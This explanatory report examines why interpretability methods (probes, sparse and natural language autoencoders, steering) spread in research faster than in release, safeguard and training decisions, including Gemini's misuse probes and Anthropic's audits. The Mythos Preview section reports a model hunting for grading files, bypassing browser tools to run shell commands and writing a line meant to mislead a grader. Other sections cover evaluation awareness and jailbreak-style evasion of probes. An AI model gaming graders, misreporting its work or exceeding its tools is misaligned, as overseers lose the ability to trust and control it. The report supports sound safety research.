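# Why interpretability research spread faster than its use in production decisions

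## What interpretability methods read, and what a production decision is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Developers design the training process for a large language model, but the training itself sets the model's billions of numerical parameters. A company can therefore sell a model that writes working software without knowing how the model does it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network, which is to know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another concrete goal, such as closer control.

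For years the largest research programmes aimed for a full explanation first and a concrete goal later. Two corporate teams have since reversed that order. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading their output.

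### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a large model, an activation has thousands of entries, and later layers use it to choose the next token.

Anyone who runs the model can print its activations, but the numbers come without meanings. A neuron is a single unit whose output is one number. Most neurons don't stand for one concept, although early researchers hoped they would. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A neuron's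 output then means little until the reader knows which combinations the neuron belongs to.

That explanation is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence. He estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of each neuron) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Some OpenAI staff called the work a major moment in the history of science, while several interpretability researchers called it fine. Mowshowitz's own view was between the two, and he did not think the work meant that interpretability would soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, methods designed to untangle superposition lose part of their original rationale, but simpler methods are unaffected because they only need a property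 to leave some regular trace in the numbers.

### One line of verse, three methods

The line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" opens a rhyming couplet. Each of the three methods below turns a model's activations on this line into something a person can use, but their outputs are very different.

A probe starts from a concept that a person has already chosen. It is a small classifier that turns activations into one score. The simplest version multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the linear probe as an average of that sum over the n tokens of a prompt:

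f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation for token j and w is the list of weights. The probe adds a constant, squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a toy model with three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the text is about cats. If those three numbers are the weights and the carrot line produces [0.1, 0.9, 0.2] (invented figures), the weighted sum is 0.08 + 0 + 0.07 = 0.15, against 0.76 for the average cat text. The cat probe therefore returns a low score for the carrot line, but detecting that the line is verse would require a separate probe for verse.

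The weights come from labelled examples. To build a probe that detects requests for help with a cyberattack, the Google DeepMind team ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model, kept the activations from a middle layer, and adjusted the weights until the scores matched the labels. The labelled examples must cover the cases that matter. The method also finds correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a high score does not show that the model itself uses the pattern the probe detected.

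A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. An encoder turns the activation z into a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero. A decoder turns h back into an approximation ẑ of the original. Training minimises

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The second adds up the strengths of all the active features, and α sets the weight of that sum. Suppose one solution uses three features with a total strength of 4 and has an error of 0.2, while another uses forty features with a total strength of 12 and has an error of 0.05. With α at 0.05, the losses are 0.4 and 0.65, so training moves toward the three-feature solution even though it rebuilds the activation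 less accurately. A higher α leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Because the penalty also weakens the features that remain active, a later variant called TopK drops it and instead keeps the K strongest features, setting the rest to zero.

For the carrot line, an SAE would return a short list of numbered features, each with a strength, perhaps one for rhyming verse, one for vegetables and one for sudden movement. A person or another model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Shu and colleagues describe a feature for "sycophantic praise" in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and one in OpenAI's GPT-4 for the idea that humans have flaws, which responded to a sentence about an imperfect but loving father. Even with good labels, the reader still has to work out what the features mean together.

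The natural language autoencoder (NLA) does that last step in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, joined two language models. A verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. The loss is a squared reconstruction error, as in the SAE, but the activation is encoded as text instead of a list of features. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the team first trained them on ordinary text summaries because an untrained verbalizer produced nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely reproduce the activation.

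The NLA researchers gave their carrot line to Claude Opus 4.6 and applied the NLA at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The NLA produced several short paragraphs describing a playful children's verse that would likely end with a joke about a rabbit. Opus 4.6 then finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A probe would not have produced this description, because it detects only what it was trained to look for, and an SAE would have given only fragments of it.

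The same output also contained fragments of verse that were not in the prompt. The loss requires a description to help rebuild the activation, but not to be true, and the team found false claims about the input at a substantial rate throughout training. They advise reading for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They also checked NLA readings with other tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An analysis of SAE features supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the question.

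In steering, a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations and observes the effect, instead of only reading the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the carrot description so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "carrots" became "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation at the line break. This worked in roughly half of the attempts, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Auditors use the same technique on evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. To get a vector for it, they subtract activations under a neutral prompt from activations under a prompt that announces a test. Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors steered against this vector in nine alignment evaluations.

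### Release, safeguards and training

A production decision is a choice about whether to release a model, what safeguard to run while it serves users, or what to change in its training. Each of these choices requires different evidence.

A release decision depends on how dangerous the model is and whether the planned protections are enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models, explains such a decision in unusual detail. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic assessed the model with automated tests and expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from it. Biologists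 gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The company concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model belongs between the thresholds, and released it with matching safeguards.

All of that evidence concerns behaviour. About four of the card's more than 200 pages cover the model's internals, in the section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. They serve as a check on other tests, because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Release decisions can also cover a whole line of models at once. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release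 of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A company can change its safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. Only Fable, the form open to everyone, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing than with Fable 5.1.

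A team deploying a safeguard has to show that its error rate and running cost are tolerable. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini, measured false alarms on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests that resemble attacks. They also measured misses on attacks in short prompts, long prompts and multi-turn conversations, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. They then paired the probe with a second language model instructed to classify prompts. A very low probe score lets the prompt through, a very high one flags it, and the language model judges the rest. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. The team had to show that the score sorts prompts correctly, but did not have to explain why Gemini produces the activations it does.

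To change training, developers need a cause they can fix or a warning early enough to act on. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to five such transcripts and found references to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, with hardly any references to other languages. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language. They later found matching examples, a data fault that a training team can repair.

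OpenAI's example, described in *How we measure alignment*, involves no such diagnosis. The company says it tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, which help it decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Its summary of the evidence behind training and deployment decisions lists evaluations, observation of models in training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing, but does not mention activations.

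### Reported, consulted, decisive

"Interpretability informed the release" can mean that a developer reported a result in a document, that the people who made the decision consulted the result along with other evidence, or that the result was decisive, meaning they would have decided differently without it.

Reporting is easy to observe. In the system card published with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The statement doesn't show whether anyone weighed this finding when deciding to release the model. Consultation is harder to observe. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour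 in real use harder to predict, and lists interpretability research among the sources Anthropic draws on. This suggests that Anthropic consulted the research, but doesn't show how much weight the research carried.

Whether a result was decisive depends on what would have happened without it. The Gemini probes are clearly decisive because they are part of the safeguard, and the company would have to run something else without them. The language-switching case is nearly as clear. The NLA readings prompted the researchers' suspicion, although someone might have found the mistranslated examples by searching the data. Neither case is a release decision. An explanation of the gap between research and production has to account for which methods became decisive and for which kind of decision, since a developer can add a finding to a system card without changing any plan.

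Six causes could explain why production use lagged behind research. Compute requirements would keep demanding methods out of live services and let lighter ones in. Reconstruction error would hold back autoencoders in particular, because whatever they fail to rebuild may be the part that matters. Simpler baselines should then beat them on practical tasks. If the obstacle is a lack of ground truth (independently known answers to check readings against), methods that people can test against labels should have spread further than methods that produce free descriptions. Academic incentives and access would matter most for work done outside the companies, where researchers gain more from a new method than from a dependable one and often cannot inspect the internals of the models that companies sell. If interpretability's outputs fit release criteria poorly, companies could still use probes in safeguards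 and diagnose problems in training, but they would continue to base release decisions on behaviour. Under commercial pressure, companies would keep the methods that fit a launch schedule and drop the ones that delay it, however informative.

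## How far research and production use diverged

The size of the gap depends a good deal on what one counts. Counting papers, workshop submissions or released tools gives quite different results for research. The only source on production use is what companies choose to publish, so anyone who wants a record has to compile it one decision at a time.

### Papers, workshops and tools

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 main-track papers at five large AI conferences. The keyword "mechanistic interpretability", which covers work on reverse-engineering the computations inside a network, appeared on 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew from 12,121 papers in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, so the topic's share rose nearly fivefold, from about 0.11% to 0.51%. It was still a small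 topic in 2025, when the keyword "large language models" appeared on about 1,296 papers.

Counts like these depend heavily on the label. The Scopus search in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found only 23 publications with the exact phrase in 2024, up from 9 in 2023 and 3 in 2022. By contrast, the knowledge graph in *Mechanist* (2026) holds about 13,000 papers and research blogs, many of which describe similar mechanisms in different terms. None of these figures measures the size of the field, but the growth is easier to trust because both yearly series more than doubled in their latest year.

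Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop have grown as fast, from 143 papers in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to its programme chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. They had read hundreds of the abstracts and often could not tell what a paper was claiming. They ran every submission through a detector of AI-written text and found much more of it than in earlier years. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions to 24%, accounting for a little over a quarter of the growth since 2024, and were more likely than average to read as AI-written. The 801 submissions therefore overstate the growth in usable research. Attendance, which is harder to inflate, was over 600 in 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

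Companies have also released extensive tools for researchers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, is a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Gemma 3 models are open, so outside researchers can run them with the tools. The release counts as research uptake because the uses that Google DeepMind cites for the first Gemma Scope are studies of hallucination, secret information stored in a model, and safer training. The team only expressed a hope that people would use the new tools to debug AI agents and build safeguards.

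By November 2026 the literature was large enough for a survey with 27 authors, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) organised it around whether understanding models makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suited to the serious failures that behavioural methods miss.

### Who uses the research

Paper counts cannot show whether anyone uses the results. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure use within natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software, in *From Insights to Actions*. The papers they studied date from 2018 to 2023 and their survey from the spring of 2024, so the evidence is now old, but nobody has done an equivalent study of production use.

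The study collected every paper from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, along with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, for a network of 185,384 papers. A classifier predicted the topics of the papers from outside the two conferences. On two check sets, it labelled 78% and 88% of papers correctly. The study defined "interpretability and analysis" broadly, as any work aimed at a deeper understanding of how models behave or operate, so the category includes work that doesn't examine activations. The study also included a survey of 138 people, 61% of whom did not work in the area.

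Interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout the period. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, and most citations came from outside the subfield. Of the respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress since 2019 would have been slower without it, though not impossible. Of the five areas they were asked about, respondents rated it least important for engineering large language models, the area closest to a production decision, and 31% said it was not important there.

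Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from outside interpretability research that drew heavily on one of the subfield's ten most-cited works. More than a third proposed a new method. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Other researchers cited the influential interpretability papers mainly as background.

Two years later, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) described this influence as mainly conceptual, because most citations do not credit a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach co-wrote both papers, but the later description is more negative than the original. It fits the typical citation but understates the third of heavily influenced papers that built something. Neither description covers production use, since only one survey respondent was an industry practitioner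 who did not do research, and the citation network started from two academic conferences. The earlier study does show that other researchers read this work and build on it, so low use in production needs an explanation other than neglect.

Orgad and colleagues also propose a stricter test, under which a decision counts as an action only if people would not have made it without the interpretability result. This report uses the same standard for "decisive". Many papers fall well short of it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

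### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The record of production use can start with a release decision in September 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a long section on white-box investigations, which study the model's internals. Auditors compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training and exaggerated the differences between versions' predictions to bring out behaviour that would otherwise be rare. They then inhibited the internal representations of evaluation awareness in honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and longer auditing conversations, and trained probes to detect evaluation awareness.

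According to one reader's page count in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, these investigations take up 26 pages of a 65-page alignment section, which makes up 44% of the system card. Auditors are unlikely to have done so much work for results nobody meant to read, so Anthropic probably consulted the findings. The page count is not evidence that they would have changed the release.

### Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6

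In early 2026 Anthropic's auditors used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to trace language switching in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to faulty training examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the NLA descriptions for language names and counted the matches along each of their five transcripts, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. NLAs often invent details, so the researchers compared how often the descriptions named the language each transcript eventually switched to with how often they named the others. If the descriptions had invented languages at random, they would have named the others about as often, but they hardly named them at all.

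The descriptions also suggested why the model switched languages. In the Russian case, it seemed to represent the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English, based on very slight cues. This pointed the researchers to the supervised fine-tuning data, which consists of prompts paired with example responses. A model trained on prompts that had been translated into English, with responses left in the original language, would learn to detect traces of another language in English text and answer in that language.

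The NLA narrowed an open-ended search through the training data to a search for one describable mistake. The fault itself was already obvious, because the replies were in the wrong language. The case study ends when the faulty data is found and does not include rates of language switching before and after a repair. The team reports tracing a second unusual behaviour to its training data in a similar way.

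### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview in training

Anthropic also used interpretability on its next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for faults that nobody had yet noticed. The model's system card, published in April 2026, describes the method. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts that worried them, including reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrasting sets of text, which the researchers used to find the matching SAE features. They then added features that had stood out in earlier investigations.

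They then sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning at intervals and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. If that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, the system flagged the transcript.

A percentile threshold finds unusual transcripts, and unusual is a long way from bad. By construction, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. With 50 features that behaved independently (an invented number), the share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag would be

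1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or nearly two in five. Most of the work therefore came after the flag. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the team removed those in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst clusters themselves.

In one of Anthropic's three examples, the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model was doing a task in a web browser and decided its tools were not good enough. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands, which can control the machine directly. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while it planned and did this.

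In the remaining example, the task required the model to delete files, but a bug in the training scenario had left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. Although this solution was valid, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as the model considered it. The company worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction while representing the act as wrong, and that this lesson might spread to other situations. A reviewer who saw only the finished task would have had little reason to examine the transcript closely.

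Anthropic says it sometimes mitigated training problems that the feature monitoring revealed, but it does not say whether any of the three examples led to a change. It never used the feature values as a training signal. Rewarding a model for keeping a feature's value low may teach it to hide the pattern and keep the behaviour. The team also monitored the model's behaviour separately during training, so it is hard to know how many of the problems would have been found without the feature monitoring.

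The audit of the same model also used its internals in other ways. In one training transcript, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its answer saying it had used none. NLA descriptions suggested that it meant the line to mislead a grader, which its written reasoning never mentioned. Researchers also had some success tracing destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, to training data that rewarded them. The final version of the model took such actions less often, though Anthropic does not credit the interpretability work with the improvement.

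Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the hacking abilities the model had shown in testing, not because of interpretability findings. The company had already held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use.

### What the companies disclose

The table sorts the main entries by whether the evidence was reported, consulted or decisive.

| Date | Developer and model | Decision | Evidence from internals | Degree of use |
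|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Release | Comparison across training, steering, probes | Consulted |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Release | Steering against evaluation awareness | Consulted |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Training | NLA descriptions that led to malformed data | Decisive for the diagnosis |
| 2026 | Google, Gemini | Safeguard | Misuse probes | Decisive |
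| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Training | SAE feature monitoring | Consulted, with some action |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Release | Studies of destructive actions and awareness of graders | Reported |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Release | Signs that the model knew some actions were transgressive | Reported |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Release | Check on the reliability of behavioural tests | Consulted |

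Anthropic has the most entries in the table, partly because it publishes so much. Google's entry comes from a research paper on probes, so a reader who looked only at release documents could easily miss it. OpenAI has no entry because its summary of the evidence behind its decisions doesn't mention activations. This is a difference in what the companies disclose, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI makes no use of model internals.

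Anthropic's published methods can lag months behind the ones it uses. Its auditors applied an early form of the NLA to Opus 4.6 and then to Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview system card, released in April, said the training details would come later, and Anthropic published the full method on 7 May.

Page counts are also a poor guide to use. Studies of internals filled about 18% of the Sonnet 4.5 card and 13% of the Mythos Preview card (some 32 of roughly 245 pages), but at most 2% of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have relied on internals less by then, but it may equally have come to treat the work as routine or have published it elsewhere.

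### The part of the gap that remains

Comparing 100 conference papers with eight table rows would overstate the gap, because a handful of companies make these decisions and a single probe can check every request a model receives. The gap has narrowed most in safeguards, where probes now run on both Gemini and Claude. No entry in the table shows an SAE or an NLA used this way.

In training, the richer methods have helped diagnose a fault and find suspicious transcripts, but both examples come from one company. Auditors have repeatedly examined models' internals for release decisions since September 2025, but there is no entry in which a finding about internals is known to have decided whether a model was released.

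The delay between research and use also varies a great deal by method. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing research to 2016–2019, well before Google described its production probes in 2026. Researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, and Anthropic was using them to monitor a training run about two years later. The NLA was used in an audit before its inventors had published it. A general slowness to adopt new research can't explain why the delay was shorter for newer methods. An explanation also has to account for why only probes became live safeguards, why the richer methods appear mainly in one developer's own investigations, and why release decisions are still based on models' behaviour.

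## Compute cost, and the cheap probes that reached production

The simplest explanation for why only probes became live safeguards is that they need little compute. A safeguard has to run on every request, whereas an auditor can pick a few transcripts and spend days on them. If compute determines which methods companies adopt, the methods that need the most should be used only where someone can choose what to examine.

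Every method requires compute for training, usually once per model, and then for each token it examines. The per-token compute matters more for a safeguard, because a popular model processes far more tokens in service than a probe needs for training.

### The cost of examining one token

Companies rarely publish the dimensions of their models, so this example uses an invented one with 100 billion parameters and activations 8,192 numbers wide. Running the model, called a forward pass, takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token because each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition.

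A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8,192 numbers in an activation, or about 16,000 operations. The model has to compute the activation anyway, so the probe adds no other computation. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same amount of computation for every feature in its dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs far more, because its verbalizer is a language model as large as the one under study and generates about 500 tokens for each activation.

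| Method (illustrative model) | Extra operations per token | Compared with the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 16,000 | Less than a ten-millionth |
| SAE encoder, 1 million features | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8% |
| SAE encoder, 34 million features | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 times |
| NLA description | 10¹⁴ | 500 times |

Using an NLA to read all of a 100,000-token transcript would require generating 50 million tokens of description, about the length of several hundred novels. The ratio in the table probably understates the hardware time needed, since hardware can process a whole prompt in parallel but must generate a description one token at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and production audits often involve longer transcripts. They also rule out running an NLA on every token of a production reinforcement learning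 run, where they think SAEs or probes might scale.

The SAE figures are for computing all million features, which is necessary when exploring which ones are active. In a standard encoder, each feature has its own row of weights, so a team that wants to monitor 50 known features can compute only those. That takes 50 × 16,000, or 800,000, operations per token, about the same as 50 probes. The TopK variant is an exception, because finding the K strongest features requires computing all of them.

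### The cost of training

The NLA team reports one training cost in detail, for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. That is about $1,700 at an assumed $3 an hour, not counting the initial training on text summaries. Reinforcement learning raised the share of the variation in activations that the NLA could reproduce from 38% to 71%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the full process may be too expensive for the largest models, though Anthropic did pay for it on Claude Opus 4.6. The team also found, without studying it carefully, that an NLA trained on one version of a model tends to work on others fine-tuned from the same base, which would spread the cost over several models.

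Published figures for large SAEs, such as those for Gemma Scope 2, describe size better than computing time, but the compute for the invented model can be roughly estimated. A 34-million-feature SAE would have about 5.6 × 10¹¹ weights in its encoder and decoder together, and training without shortcuts takes about six operations per weight per token. Training it on 10 billion tokens (another invented number) would take about 3 × 10²² operations. Training the model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴, so the SAE would need about half a percent as much compute. Training an SAE for each of 80 layers would take nearly half as much compute as training the model. A developer can easily afford to cover one layer, as Anthropic did when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, but covering every layer would be a serious expense.

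Probes are so much cheaper to train that the labelled examples are the scarce ingredient, as Google's work on Gemini shows.

### Labels for the Gemini probes

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published their work on probes they built for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are a hard subject to test these probes on because an attacker's request can look very much like one from a defender checking their own systems, and both resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common.

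Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short attack prompts and "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Easier harmless examples came from ordinary Gemini traffic, stripped of personal information. The team also generated conversations in which a user starts innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. After the team kept only part of the data from some of these sources, the training set held 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were multi-turn conversations.

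The team saved the activations to disk, so it could try new probes on a small machine without running Gemini again. It trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. This selection helped a little, but changing the probe's design helped over 13 times as much.

### Why long prompts defeated the early designs

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the training examples were short. To test long prompts, the researchers surrounded requests with public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They put attacks at the beginning, the end, or just before the last block of code. The standard linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 99% of these attacks.

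The probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores across all tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that each of an attack's 200 tokens scores +5 and every other token scores −1. In a 400-token prompt, the average is +2, which is easy to detect. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.9987, almost the same as the −1 the probe would return with no attack.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which the weights depend on the activations themselves:

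f = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation for token j after a small neural network transforms it, q determines how much weight the token gets, and v determines its score. The full version adds up several such "heads", each with its own q and v. It does better on short prompts, but it missed 88% of the long attacks. Even if every attack token in the invented example had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack would get only 18% of the total weight, because there are so many ordinary tokens.

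The obvious fix is to take the highest score anywhere in the prompt, so that harmless text cannot dilute an attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already tried a version of this at Anthropic in 2025, using the peak of a moving average of the token scores. Kramár's team tested the same method on Gemini. It missed under 2% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 14% of long harmless prompts and on 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. When the maximum score decides, any single token can set off an alarm. If one harmless token in a million does so, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts will raise a false alarm.

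For its later experiments, the team chose a compromise design that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest. This probe can detect an attack that stands out only within its own window, and it usually averages a stray high score with neighbouring scores. The team also built a family of probes called MultiMax, in which each head selects its highest-scoring token. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well, tried about 2,500 further designs and also arrived at taking a maximum.

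| Classifier | Weighted test error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, peak of moving average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
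| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

Training the attention probe directly on long prompts also fixed the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. In the invented model, one layer's activations take up about 16 kilobytes per token, so a million-token prompt would need 16 gigabytes. Google's long-prompt activations would not fit in its accelerators' memory, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out. Training requirements therefore influenced the design even for probes, but they did not prevent anyone from using the method.

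### The threshold and the second model

A probe returns a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as an attack. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on their validation sets:

loss = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. An extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as 10 extra points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack (a made-up rate), the selected probe's false alarm rate of 0.7% on short coding prompts would produce about 700 false alarms for each real attack.

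Earlier in the project, the team had given missed attacks a weight of 1. Under that weight, false alarms fell, but a larger version of the selected probe missed 70% of disguised attacks, compared with 51% under the final weights. Interpretability research can't supply these weights, because they reflect how many attacks a company will tolerate to avoid annoying its customers.

The false alarms are a good reason to check the probe's results with a second model. In the cascade described earlier, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Nearly all the cost comes from the language model, so it is roughly proportional to the share of prompts passed on. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could make fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They give the share passed on at the lowest-error setting as 8% in one place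 and about 3% in another. Sending more prompts than this to the language model made the results worse, because it then overrode correct decisions by the probe.

On its own, the selected probe used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model classifier. Accuracy was less impressive. The researchers write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their results its weighted error was 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21%. Given the wide uncertainty, "comparable", the word they use elsewhere, is a fairer description.

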